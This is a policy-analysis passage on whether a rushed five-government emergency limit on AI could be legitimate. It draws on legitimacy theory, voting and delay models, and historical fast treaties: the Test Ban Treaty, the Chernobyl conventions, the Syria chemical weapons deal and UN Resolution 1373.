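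Secret evidence differs from secret bargaining. Buchanan and Keohane accept that negotiators who bargain in public may take aggressive positions for show, making a breakdown more likely. They still want a very strong presumption of openness, because public discussion can correct the harms of too much openness, but the public cannot respond to secret action by officials who are not accountable to it. Negotiating in private and then publishing the reasons fits this view fairly well.

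Publishing reasons achieves little unless someone outside the institution reads and challenges them. In fields like human rights and the environment, many independent groups each hold pieces of information about what institutions do. Officials know that somebody may put those pieces together but cannot predict when, and Buchanan and Keohane think this "productive uncertainty" gives them a reason to behave. Creating that uncertainty takes many organisations with their own expertise and money, which nobody can assemble during a two-week crisis. An institution's legitimacy thus depends partly on the organisations around it, and governments that want to be able to act quickly on AI later have a reason to support independent critics now, including critics in countries without large AI companies.

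The main objection to this part of the standard is that it treats political conflict as a shortage of knowledge. Karlsson Schaffer argues that people know enough about global institutions to disagree over what they are for, and that someone has to make a decision when deliberation ends. He adds that accountability means punishing those who fail. Choe, in *Just International Normative Structure*, similarly objects that the standard lacks procedures for impartial review and mechanisms for enforcement. Buchanan and Keohane partly anticipate these objections. They list moral disagreement separately from uncertainty, include sanctions in their definition of accountability and expect national legislatures to impose them. But legislatures in the five countries have little reason to punish their governments for harming people in other countries. The main objection is largely right for an AI limit.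 If Brazil and the United States had the same test results, they could still disagree about which of them should give up more, so outside states would need some power over the rule as well as information about it.

### When the alternative is grim

Buchanan and Keohane treat the three substantive tests as "counting principles", a term from the philosopher John Rawls, meaning that the more of them an institution satisfies, and the more fully, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. They think that in extraordinary circumstances an institution might fail one or two and still be legitimate if there is no feasible alternative institution, if having none would be grim enough, and if there is reason to believe that the institution has the resources and political will to correct its failing.

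The allowance depends on how much is at stake. A body that lacked integrity might still be legitimate if it gave important protection to basic human rights and the alternatives were worse, but slow progress in freeing trade could not excuse a body that abused human rights. The allowance is much easier to justify for an AI limit that might prevent mass deaths than for one that mainly protects jobs or prices.

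Under a deadline, governments can easily claim that the alternative is grim and that nothing better is available, since both claims describe the emergency they are already declaring. The condition about self-correction is harder to satisfy because it concerns the governments themselves. A new group has no record of admitting mistakes, and its members may benefit from some of them. It could offer evidence of good intentions by giving something up at the start. For example, the five governments could pay in advance for a review body they do not control, or agree that the limit ends on a set date if the review has not taken place. A statement that they "remain committed to improvement" should count for almost nothing, because it does not require them to give anything up.

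Buchanan and Keohane also apply the exception only to the three substantive tests, not to the epistemic virtues. This makes sense because outsiders who cannot get information cannot tell whether the alternative really is grim or whether anyone is correcting the failing. An emergency might therefore excuse an institution for being unproven, but much less for being impossible to examine.

Even a successful claim to the exception would not give the five governments a monopoly on rule-making. *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* (2011), an article on the use of force to prevent humanitarian disasters, describes the UN Security Council as arguably legitimate but too defective to have "exclusive legitimacy", which would oblige everyone else not to act in its field without its permission. Similarly, states could have good reason to follow a hurried AI limit for now and remain entirely free to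 draft a better one.

### Whether passing gives a reason to obey

Even if the limit passes most of the tests, a government that thinks it mistaken might ask why it should comply. Christiano argues that Buchanan and Keohane never properly answer this. If an institution tends to do good, a government could still obey it only when it requires something good. The government would then have a reason to follow the good rules, but not a content-independent reason, which would apply whatever the rules required.

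Lefkowitz answers with an idea from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Roughly, someone has authority over you if following their directions would help you act on the reasons that already apply to you better than relying on your own judgement would, and if getting the matter right is more important than deciding it for yourself. Governments know little about people abroad and have strong incentives to favour their own citizens, so they are poor judges of what they owe to foreigners, and a global body needs only to judge better than they do. Lefkowitz reads the whole 2006 standard as a list of evidence that officials are making a good-faith effort to find out what justice requires.

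Christiano accepts that institutions can have authority of this kind but considers it weaker and more tenuous, because it depends on expected effects that people dispute. He also doubts Raz's formula, and adapts a case from Bernard Williams in which a chemist who opposes the Nazis agrees to run their weapons factory, knowing that a more eager scientist would produce more. The chemist serves his own aims best by following orders, but the Nazis have no authority over him. This is a good reason not to rely on the formula alone. It is a weaker objection to Lefkowitz's position, since an institution that violates basic rights would also fail the requirement of minimal moral acceptability.

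A deadline affects this argument in two ways. In the first weeks of an AI emergency, a small country's ministry would know far less about the danger than the five governments, so it might well do better by following them than by guessing. But much of the evidence of good faith that Lefkowitz relies on would not exist yet. This again supports provisional compliance. The ministry would have good reason to halt a risky project for a few weeks, but much less reason to dismantle a laboratory it could not rebuild.

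Weighing all this may still not produce a clear verdict. Choe objects that the standard has drifted from legitimacy towards good governance and does not establish whether a given institution is legitimate. Karlsson Schaffer thinks it is better understood as a list of values that often conflict, partly because time is scarce, and that people have to balance by political judgement. He would also make explicit to whom power must be justified, and suggests Bernard Williams's simpler demand that it be justifiable to each person subject to it. His reading is more useful under a deadline, because a single verdict of "legitimate" on day 14 would hide which criteria the five governments had met and which they had only promised to meet.

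The list need not apply in the same way to everything an institution does. *A Function-Sensitive Approach to the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (Erman, 2018) argues that the right principle may depend on an institution's function, such as making law, making policy, implementing it or monitoring it, and develops five principles that vary by function. This distinction is useful in emergencies because haste affects these functions unequally. The five governments may have only two weeks to write an AI limit, but inspectors will enforce it for months or years. Lack of time might excuse limited participation in writing the limit without excusing secret inspections or the absence of appeals.

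However, the functions are not always easy to separate. A limit written in two weeks will probably use vague terms such as "dangerous ability", and inspectors will have to decide what those terms mean. In doing so, they will be making rules, and they will not have the two-week deadline as a reason for not consulting the people those rules affect.

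## What formal models say about deciding sooner or later

Buchanan and Keohane's test of comparative benefit depends on how much better a slower decision would be and how much harm the delay would do. Formal models make that comparison explicit. The examples below use mostly invented numbers, but they show which facts would justify haste.

### How many governments have to agree

The economists James Buchanan (not Allen Buchanan, Keohane's co-author) and Gordon Tullock asked how many members of a group should have to agree before it acts. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, they argue that if only a few members have to agree, those few will often impose decisions that hurt the rest, but if nearly everyone has to agree, the group spends a lot of time and effort bargaining. The best rule minimizes the sum of the harm and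 the bargaining effort.

A decision rule requires the consent of n out of N members. The cost a member expects from decisions others impose, X(n), falls as n rises and reaches zero at n = N, when everyone has a veto. The cost of reaching a decision, D(n), rises with n. The best rule is the n that minimises X(n) + D(n).

*The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the book, explains why D(n) rises so steeply near unanimity. Under unanimity, each member can hold out for the whole gain from the agreement, but when a decision needs only some members' consent, the others can replace anyone who demands too much.

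When a decision is urgent, each week of bargaining does harm, which adds to D(n). Suppose ten governments are choosing a voting rule, and bargaining does harm only by delaying the decision.

| Consents required | Expected cost of imposed decisions | Weeks to agree | Total if a week costs 1 | Total if a week costs 5 | Total if a week costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 1 | 61 | 65 | 70 |
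| 4 | 35 | 2 | 37 | 45 | **55** |
| 6 | 18 | 4 | 22 | **38** | 58 |
| 8 | 5 | 8 | **13** | 45 | 85 |
| 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 100 | 200 |

The best threshold drops from eight governments to six and then to four as delay becomes more harmful. Four is less than half, but Buchanan and Tullock don't treat a simple majority as special.

They make an exception for decisions that take away established rights or property. The harm from an imposed decision then stays high until almost everyone has a veto, and a member without one may prefer no collective action at all. An order to close a laboratory is such a decision. The host government would want a veto most in an emergency, which is also when granting it one would be most harmful to the others.

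The model leaves out a lot that matters for a global rule, because it counts only costs to members of the group. If N is five governments, X(n) is zero once all five agree, whatever their limit does to the other 188 UN members. Buchanan and Tullock also assume that people choose a voting rule before they know which side of later votes they will be on. They say their analysis has little relevance to a society with a sharp, lasting division in which one side already has the advantage. Governments with leading AI companies know which side they are on. The model is therefore a better argument for an emergency voting rule that many countries adopt in advance than for one that five of them choose during the crisis.

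It also assumes that the losers of a vote will comply. Giovanni Maggi and Massimo Morelli drop that assumption in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, where no outside power can force a sovereign state to follow a collective decision. Unanimity is then the best rule in a wide range of cases. A lower voting threshold may produce an AI limit sooner, but that helps little if the outvoted governments ignore the limit.

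### Majorities in a hurry

Buchanan and Tullock treat disagreement as a conflict of interests. Governments facing a new AI danger may also disagree because some of them are wrong about it, and a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 deals with such mistakes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it, the theorem concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each member is right with the same probability p, greater than one half, and their votes are independent, then a majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches certainty.

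If the number of members n is odd and each member is right with probability p, the probability that the majority is right is the sum, for i from (n+1)/2 to n, of (n choose i) · pⁱ · (1−p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ. With five members who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the probabilities that exactly three, four or five are right are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which add up to about 68 per cent. With 15 members, the total is about 79 per cent.

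Haste makes each member less accurate. If accuracy falls from 60 to 55 per cent, a majority of 15 members is right about 65 per cent of the time, which is worse than a majority of five members who had time to study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems* gives the group sizes needed for a majority to be right more than 80 per cent of the time: 17 members at 60 per cent accuracy, 71 at 55 per cent and 1,771 at 51 per cent. If each member is right less than half the time, adding members makes the majority less accurate. With 15 members who are each right 45 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 35 per cent of the time.

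Whether a hurried group should be small depends on whether its members must split a fixed amount of study time or can all study until the same deadline. *More, better or different?* (Arrhenius and Markström, 2024) models members who become more accurate the longer they study. If they must split the time, one person who uses all of it does better than several who share it, unless working together makes the several learn much faster. Seven members would have to learn more than three times as fast. If everyone can study until the deadline, a larger group does better than a lone expert unless the expert learns much faster, more than twice as fast as the members of a group of seven. A two-week deadline is mostly the second case, since twenty ministries can read a report as quickly as five can. It becomes more like the first if experts have to take turns testing the AI system, or if one small team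 has to brief every government.

Haste also makes votes less independent, which can undo most of the benefit of having many voters. In one standard model, members sometimes copy an opinion leader. If each of 15 members would be right 60 per cent of the time on their own, but 14 of them copy the leader half the time, the majority is right about 61 per cent of the time instead of 79, hardly better than the leader alone. In the simulations in *Indecision and accuracy under social information across groups sizes* (2026), members who could see others' choices decided much faster, and the errors in large groups came mainly from members who rushed to follow a wrong first decision. Five governments that announce their view on the first day could similarly lead everyone they consult afterwards to follow them, even if they are wrong.

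A secret ballot would not solve the problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes if they rely on the same evidence. If every government reads one company's test results and those results are misleading, including more governments barely improves the decision. Having a second laboratory repeat the test would help more.

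Governments short of time may also ask AI systems for advice, and those systems tend to be wrong on the same questions. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) measured how strongly errors are correlated across openly available models from different families. For models that are right 80 per cent of the time, most of the measured correlations imply that even an infinitely large committee would be wrong about 4 to 18 per cent of the time.

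### Diversity without numbers

Stevenson (2016), in *The Wisdom of the Many in Global Governance*, accepts that full independence is unrealistic and argues that global bodies should instead seek diversity in how their members see and interpret the world. Having many participants doesn't guarantee this diversity. UN climate talks draw nearly 200 countries and up to 15,000 delegates, yet by one count only two of the eight main ways of framing climate change in public debate are well represented there. A 2001 study of the IMF found that a very high proportion of staff were men with doctorates from North American universities, and that nobody had trained outside an industrialised country. The IMF's evaluators later partly blamed "groupthink" for its failure to foresee the 2008 financial crisis.

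The IMF case is suggestive, though it doesn't show that a more varied staff would have seen the crisis coming. Stevenson also concedes that more numerous and diverse participants take longer to agree, and presents the approach as a way to better decisions, "not faster ones". But a panel of seven experts from very different countries can meet as quickly as a panel of seven from allied countries if someone has drawn up the list beforehand. Much of the delay comes from bargaining, so the five governments could put a varied panel in charge of the factual question and keep it out of the negotiations.

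This works only for questions that have a correct answer, such as whether an AI system can help an amateur make a pathogen. Stevenson accepts that some disagreements about values will remain however much knowledge people share. Condorcet's theorem gives a majority no special authority on those disagreements, and the harm to the losing side matters again.

### How long to wait

The next model is this report's own illustration, not a published result. Each week of delay causes a loss of w, and a wrong rule causes a loss of C. The chance that the rule would be wrong is e₀ at the start and e₀·exp(−kt) after t weeks of study, where k measures how fast the negotiators learn. With k = 0.5, each week removes about 39 per cent of the remaining chance of error. *Social Discounting Enables Fast and Reliable Collective Escape* (2026) gives some support for a curve of this shape. In that paper, when a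 lone decision-maker accumulates evidence about a threat, the false-alarm rate falls exponentially with the average time taken to respond to a real threat.

The expected total cost of waiting t weeks is w·t + C·e₀·exp(−kt). Waiting is worthwhile for as long as further study reduces the expected cost of error faster than delay adds harm. The two rates are equal when w = k·e₀·C·exp(−kt), so the best delay is

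t* = (1/k) · ln(k·e₀·C / w),

or zero if that is negative. The table uses k = 0.5 and e₀ = 0.4. In the last two rows, a later review catches most mistakes and cuts the cost of a wrong rule from 100 to 30.

| Cost of a wrong rule (C) | Cost of a week's delay (w) | Best delay | Chance of error when deciding | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 6.0 weeks | 2% | 8 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.4 weeks | 20% | 34 |
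| 30 | 1 | 3.6 weeks | 7% | 6 |
| 30 | 10 | 0 | 40% | 12 |

Buchanan and Keohane ask for revisability on moral grounds, but in this model it also changes how long governments should deliberate. When delay does great harm, a reliable review makes it best to decide at once, even with a 40 per cent chance of being wrong, and cuts the expected loss by almost two thirds. Revisability is only a partial substitute for deliberation, because when delay does little harm, governments should still study the issue for more than three weeks.

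The formula assumes that every week of delay does equal harm. If instead the harm is small until a danger arrives at the end of week two, the governments should use the full two weeks whenever the formula gives a longer delay. With w = 1 and C = 100, their chance of error would then be about 15 per cent, compared with 24 per cent if they stopped after one week.

The answer also depends on whose losses go into C. Suppose four fifths of the harm from a wrong rule would fall on countries outside the talks, and the five governments ignore it. They would put C at 20 instead of 100, and at w = 10 their best choice under the formula would be to act at once. Ignoring outsiders' losses thus shortens the delay, as a good review does, but doesn't prevent any harm.

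### When a later review cannot help

A review is useful only if governments can still undo the rule. Economists have studied this condition since *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) applied it to decisions about developing natural land. Quasi-option value is what a decision-maker gains by putting off an irreversible step until more information arrives. OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates it with a forest that a country can clear for farming now or later. Preserving the forest would be worth 320 if it turns out to hold valuable genetic information, but only 60 if it turns out to hold little. Clearing it later would be worth 140 in either case. A country that waits can find out which case it is in and take the better option. At even odds, this is worth 230 on average, compared with 190 for committing now to preserve the forest for ever.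 Clearing the forest now would also remove this choice.

The gain from waiting requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a real chance of learning something. If nothing can be learned, k is zero in the delay model and waiting only costs money. The size of the gain in practice is less clear. The OECD chapter cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified more conservation, but mattered much less than estimating the forest's ordinary values correctly.

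Putting off an AI limit until governments know more can be irreversible too. The OECD makes this point about climate change, where waiting may avoid wasted spending but allows permanent warming. If the developers of a dangerous AI system publish the files needed to run it, nobody can recall the copies. A short pause can keep both choices open, like leaving the forest standing, while an order to destroy the system's files and dismantle the laboratory is more like clearing it. The difference is one of degree, since any loss is in a sense irreversible, as Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, and even a company that pauses for three months can't get that time back.

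Even a reversible rule can last if it is never reviewed, and emergency measures have often stayed in force after the emergency ended. Suppose the governments expect a wrong rule to cause a loss of 30 if a review takes place and works, and 100 otherwise. At w = 10, deciding at once is best only if they are at least 71 per cent sure that the review will take place and work. At even odds, they should study for about half a week first. A promise of review alone would probably not justify that much confidence.

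A rule can also prevent the learning needed to review it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by waiting from learning by doing, in which people discover a technology's effects by developing or using it. A complete ban on running an AI system would leave reviewers with little new evidence about whether the ban was needed, so the limit should let independent testers continue under secure conditions. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a cap on how far a technology may advance in each period, which the regulator adjusts as information arrives. In their model, this gives society the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the developer privately knows. The regulator has to reset such a cap regularly, so review is built in. But they assume the regulator wants what is best for society, which might not be true of five governments with their own AI companies.

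The same conflict of interest could distort their estimate of w. If the true cost of a week's delay is 1 and governments that want to act put it at 10, they decide after 1.4 weeks instead of six, which raises the chance of error from 2 to 20 per cent and the expected total cost from 8 to about 21. Dismissing every alarm as self-serving would be no safer. If the true cost is 10 and sceptics persuade the governments that it is 1, waiting six weeks raises the expected total cost from 34 to about 62. The five governments should therefore ask for an independent estimate of w on the first day, because how long they should deliberate depends on it.

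## Treaties and arms deals concluded in days or weeks

The delay model assumes that negotiators begin learning on the day they meet. In the three cases below, governments had done much of that learning long before. All three concern nuclear or chemical dangers, and the final round of negotiation in each took less than a month.

### The Test Ban Treaty, 1963

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Public alarm about radioactive fallout grew, and on 31 October 1958 the three governments opened talks in Geneva on banning all tests. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) uses declassified American documents to trace why those talks failed. Instruments could detect atmospheric tests from a distance, but an underground test could look like a small earthquake. The Americans therefore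 wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 the Americans had reduced their demand from 20 visits a year to eight or ten, and President Kennedy was willing to consider five. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept two or three.

The solution was to ban tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. The United States had suggested such a ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and the Soviet Union had rejected it. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* dates Khrushchev's change of position to 2 July 1963. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, and the negotiators initialled a text on 25 July. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* counts 12 days of negotiation, but those dates allow 11 at most. ADST (2016), an oral-history archive of American diplomats, attributes the short talks to nearly a decade of earlier deliberation.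 Ministers signed the treaty on 5 August, the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and it entered into force on 10 October.

Every other government received a finished text, which it could sign or ignore. The treaty has no expiry date, but a party may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Each of the three founders can veto any amendment.

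In the following years 108 countries signed the treaty, but France and China refused. Kennedy's advisers hoped that a treaty would put pressure on China, which was close to having a bomb, or at least isolate it. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, believed that Khrushchev also wanted to isolate the Chinese. The founders were thus using the treaty partly against a government they had deliberately not invited, and that government had good reason to deny any duty to respect it. China exploded its first device in October 1964 and held 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980, and France held 50.

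The founders did stop testing in the atmosphere. Burr and Montford consider this a significant success for public health, citing a 2001 study that tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. But underground testing, which negotiators had left out of the ban in order to finish in July 1963, became routine, and the arms race continued. The nuclear powers did not sign a ban on all tests until 1996.

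The earlier years of talks also did not steadily improve what governments knew. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides agreed that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. A few months later, US Air Force analysts concluded that detection would be much harder, because they had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union. Soviet delegates correctly disputed the figures, but the analysts' work was so secret that people who doubted it could not check it, and several years passed before a re-evaluation found the error.

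### The Chernobyl conventions, 1986

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and radioactive material reached other countries before the Soviet government had warned them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) responded with two conventions. One requires a state to notify others of a nuclear accident that might affect them, and the other sets terms for requesting and providing help.

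The drafting record is in the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The agency's board ordered the work on 21 May. Experts from 62 states met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and agreed on the texts of both conventions by consensus. The agency's General Conference adopted them at a session that ended on 26 September, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. Three states consented to be bound by the notification convention that day, which was enough to bring it into force on 27 October.

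Here too the drafters had existing material to work from. The United States had proposed such agreements in 1981, and the agency had set up two groups of experts in 1982, which produced guidelines on mutual assistance and the exchange of information. The agency's staff then prepared drafts for the Vienna meeting. The accident made governments willing to agree. The American delegate remarked that until the last few months they had not been ready to adopt such conventions.

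Participation was far wider than in Moscow. Cuba, Nigeria and Iran sent experts, as did Luxembourg, which had no nuclear installations but had one of the largest nuclear plants close to its border. The group worked by consensus, so each delegation could in principle block the result, and Iran had threatened to do so.

This made the text weaker. Many delegations wanted to require states to report every kind of accident, including those involving nuclear weapons. Iran's delegate said that two countries had opposed this. On the last day, the chairman announced the final compromise, an article under which states "may" report other accidents. American, Soviet, British and Chinese delegates indicated that their governments would do so voluntarily. As James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's model would suggest, the veto gave the most power to the governments that could most easily do without an agreement.

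The experts left out other things as well:

- They wrote no rules on compensating the victims of an accident that crosses a border. Luxembourg's delegate said that his government was very unlikely to sign the assistance convention, because it did not settle who was responsible.
- They set no threshold for reporting. A state must notify others of a release that could be "of radiological safety significance" to them, but nobody defined the phrase. The Dutch delegate pointed out that the state where the accident happened would be the first to decide whether it applied.
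- They dropped a reference to planning for emergencies in advance, which Iran had proposed and the United States opposed.

India's delegate complained that the drafts had "congenital defects", but did not block them. His complaint is on record because the chairman attached a summary of the final session to the drafts sent to governments. The summary contains statements from more than thirty delegations, many of them critical. It let governments that had not been in Vienna see what the experts had disputed, who had objected and why. Such a record takes very little time to prepare, so a deadline is a poor reason to omit one.

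States also kept much control over their consent. They could sign first and ratify later, apply the conventions provisionally in the meantime, and opt out of compulsory dispute settlement. They could withdraw on a year's notice, and a majority of parties could call a conference to amend the text. Argentina's delegate still objected that a signature would count as full consent unless the state said otherwise, so a government could take on obligations by saying nothing.

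The notification convention now has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. This is good evidence that governments accept the rule but weak evidence that it works, because severe accidents are rare and the state with the most to hide first judges whether to report one.

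### Syria's chemical weapons, 2013

On 21 August 2013 a chemical attack killed large numbers of people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes against the Syrian government. On 14 September, after about three days of talks in Geneva, the American and Russian foreign ministers announced a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons by the middle of 2014. *Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013), from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), contains the full text. The two governments promised to draft a decision for the council of the OPCW, which carries out the treaty banning chemical weapons, and to seek a UN Security Council resolution. Both bodies acted on 27 September, 13 days later. An OPCW spokesman put the council's vote at 12:38 a.m., according to Agence France-Presse's *Chemical watchdog adopts Syrian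 disarmament plan*.

The negotiators needed little new law. The Chemical Weapons Convention already banned the weapons, required each member to declare its stocks, and let the council set a timetable for states that joined late. The OPCW already employed inspectors, who were to start work in Syria by 1 October. The American and Russian governments had also agreed on an estimate of Syria's stocks, and their security staffs had drawn up a "universal matrix" as the basis for a working plan. The negotiators' main remaining tasks were to set deadlines and to give inspectors access to any site in the country.

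The other members of the 41-seat council received a draft that two governments had written. Syria, which was not yet a party to the convention and attended the meeting by invitation, received the same draft. The Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said he had not spoken to Syrian officials during the Geneva talks.

Syria formally consented. It deposited its accession to the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September and agreed to apply it at once, a month before it would otherwise have taken effect. But a government that joins a treaty under threat of attack hardly consents freely, and President Bashar al-Assad's government had little claim to speak for the people of Ghouta. The case for the deal rested on its purpose and expected results. The deal also imposed no new duty on any other state, unlike the Security Council's general rules on terrorism.

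The Syrian agreement had the closest supervision of the three. Under the OPCW's *Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013), Syria had seven days to supply details of its stocks and 30 days to make a full declaration. OPCW staff had to report to the organisation's council every month, and the council had to meet within 24 hours if they reported a delay. The council said its decision did not create a precedent. Enforcement was the weak point. The framework called for the Security Council to respond to violations with measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows sanctions and force. This would take another vote, which Russia, Assad's ally, could veto.

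By the end of 2014, Syria had handed over the chemicals it had declared, and ships had taken them abroad for destruction. A review at that point might have judged the deal a success, but inspectors had also begun to find gaps in the declaration. OPCW (2026) reported that by January 2026 they had raised 26 issues with it and resolved only seven. OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons at Ltamenah in March 2017. The council pointed out that, if so, Syria could not have declared and destroyed everything. Members suspended Syria's rights under the convention in 2021, but the missing weapons remained unaccounted for.

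Only a change of government brought Syria's undeclared chemical weapons to light. After Assad fell in December 2024, his successors opened sites and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, their UN representative said in UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In May 2026 the Syrian authorities reported finding 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions similar to those used at Ghouta, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Syria finds remnants of Assad's chemical weapons*. By September they had destroyed at least 42 bombs. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) describes this as the first such effort since 2014.

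Robert Keohane and Allen Buchanan divide accountability into standards, information and sanctions. The deal on Syria's chemical weapons set clear standards and produced enough information for outsiders to suspect within a year that Syria was not meeting them, but it lacked an effective sanction. Haste had little to do with that, since Russia would probably have protected its ally even after a year of talks. The deal still removed a large stock of these weapons from a country at war, which waiting for a better agreement might not have done.

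### How much of the speed was real

The table puts the six questions to each case and adds two rows, on earlier work and on what negotiators left out.

| | Test Ban Treaty | Chernobyl conventions | Syria deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Three governments | Experts from 62 states, working by consensus | Two governments wrote the plan; two councils adopted it |
| Length of final talks | 11 days | 26 days | About 3 days, then 13 to the formal decisions |
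| Earlier work | Talks since 1958; offers of a limited ban since 1959 | US proposal of 1981; guidelines; staff drafts | A treaty, an inspectorate and a shared estimate of stocks |
| Time to take effect | 66 days from signature | 31 days from adoption (notification) | Immediate |
| Consent that remained | Sign or stay out; withdraw | Sign or stay out; withdraw; opt out of some articles | Syria joined under threat of attack |
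| Published reasons | Kennedy's television address; Senate debate | Delegations' statements, including objections | The framework; UN inspectors' report on Ghouta |
| Review or expiry | No expiry; founders can veto amendments | No expiry; a majority can call an amending conference | Monthly reports; emergency meetings |
| Left out | Underground tests | A duty to report weapons accidents; liability; a threshold | An automatic penalty |
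| Result | Founders stopped atmospheric tests; France and China did not | Wide membership; few real tests | Declared stocks destroyed; hidden stocks found in 2026 |

The Test Ban Treaty took four years and nine months from the start of the Geneva talks, about 150 times as long as the meeting in Moscow. The Chernobyl conventions took five years from the American proposal. The Syria deal comes closest to being fast, since its whole political history lasted a few weeks, but it applied an existing rule to one more state, which is a much smaller task than writing a new one. None of the three cases shows governments producing a new kind of global rule from nothing in two weeks.

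Earlier work explains only part of the speed. In each case the negotiators also set aside the issue most likely to delay them. That may be sensible, because a limited ban that stops fallout is better than five more years of argument about inspections. But once the crisis has passed, governments may have little reason to return to that issue. Negotiators who dropped inspections from an AI limit to finish by day 14 could not assume that anyone would add them on day 100.

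The cases also differ in how much a short deadline limited participation. The 62 delegations in Vienna needed about two weeks more than the three in Moscow. Having many participants did not prevent a quick agreement, though it probably helped that they met in one place, with a chairman, working groups and a text to amend. But to agree so quickly, the delegations made concessions in the text to the most reluctant governments.

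### The negotiations that failed

All three cases are in the historical record because they ended in an agreement. Hurried negotiations that fail usually leave no treaty to find, so we cannot use a list of fast treaties to estimate how often fast negotiation works. Such a list can also make earlier work look more important than it was.

Suppose governments attempt 100 fast agreements, 90 of them after years of preparation, and one attempt in five succeeds with or without preparation. That produces 20 agreements, 18 of them prepared. Someone who picks three of the 20 at random has about a 72 per cent chance of picking three prepared ones, even though preparation made no difference to success.

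How negotiators used the earlier work is better evidence of its effect than a count of cases. The Moscow treaty closely followed a four-year-old American idea. The experts in Vienna amended drafts that the agency's staff had given them, and the Syria decision relied on two paragraphs of an existing convention. If this material had not existed, the negotiators would have had to produce it during the final talks or do without it. So earlier work very probably saved time in these three cases, although they cannot show how much it raises the odds of success elsewhere.

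*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) compares the responses to the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and Covid-19, and concludes that governing in a crisis works best when institutions, expertise and monitoring already exist. This is one reason the paper calls for treaty frameworks for AI to be drafted in advance. The comparison usefully includes a poor response, the disjointed one to Covid-19, but three crises are too few to separate the effect of preparation from other causes.

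An attempt to agree on a nuclear test ban at a summit failed in 1960. By that spring, negotiators in Geneva had agreed on the outline of a treaty that would ban all but small underground tests and temporarily halt those. Two questions remained for the leaders to settle in Paris in May: how many inspections to allow and how long the halt should last. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the chance of an agreement at the summit disappeared.

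The leaders might have failed anyway, since they were still arguing about the number of inspections three years later. But the attempt involved the same three governments as the treaty of 1963, the same subject and much of the same preparation, which suggests that preparation is not enough. An unrelated quarrel in the same week can ruin negotiations that depend on one short meeting. The failure also left no treaty to secure the voluntary pause in testing that had accompanied the talks since 1958. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, the United States followed within weeks, and the two sides tested more than 200 weapons by the end of 1962.

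## Emergency decisions by small bodies, and what became of them

A treaty binds only the governments that join it, so a hurried negotiation can end with nothing if one government walks out. Some bodies avoid this problem because they already have power over countries that take no part in their decisions. When states join the UN, they agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions, so the Council's 15 members can bind all the others without asking them again. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the groups of officials who set banking standards have similar but weaker influence. Governments that wanted an AI limit to apply everywhere within two weeks might well turn to such a body.

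The consent behind such decisions is real but old and very general. A country that accepted the UN Charter in 1960 had not agreed to any particular rule about bank accounts in 2001. Its reason to comply therefore depends heavily on what happens afterwards, especially on whether anyone can correct the decision or take the new power away.

### A law for every country in 17 days

On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1373. It required every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze suspects' assets, tighten border controls and share intelligence. Kreuder-Sonnen (2019), in *International authority and the emergency problematique*, reports that the United States drafted most of the text, with occasional British help, and that the Council held no public debate. The deputy ambassador of Colombia, then a Council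 member, later explained the silence: "Who would dare to say anything in that moment?"

The UN Security Council had often ordered states to act, but usually in a particular conflict, as when it imposed sanctions on Iraq for invading Kuwait. Resolution 1373 dealt with terrorism in general and had no end date, so it worked like a law. Much of its content came from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing that only a minority of states had ratified. Other states had been free to stay out until the Council made the treaty's main rules compulsory.

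Several international lawyers concluded that the Council had exceeded its powers. Its permanent members replied that the Charter lets the Council decide what threatens peace and how to respond. That reply is plausible given the Charter's broad wording, but it does not show that the Council was a good place to write such a law.

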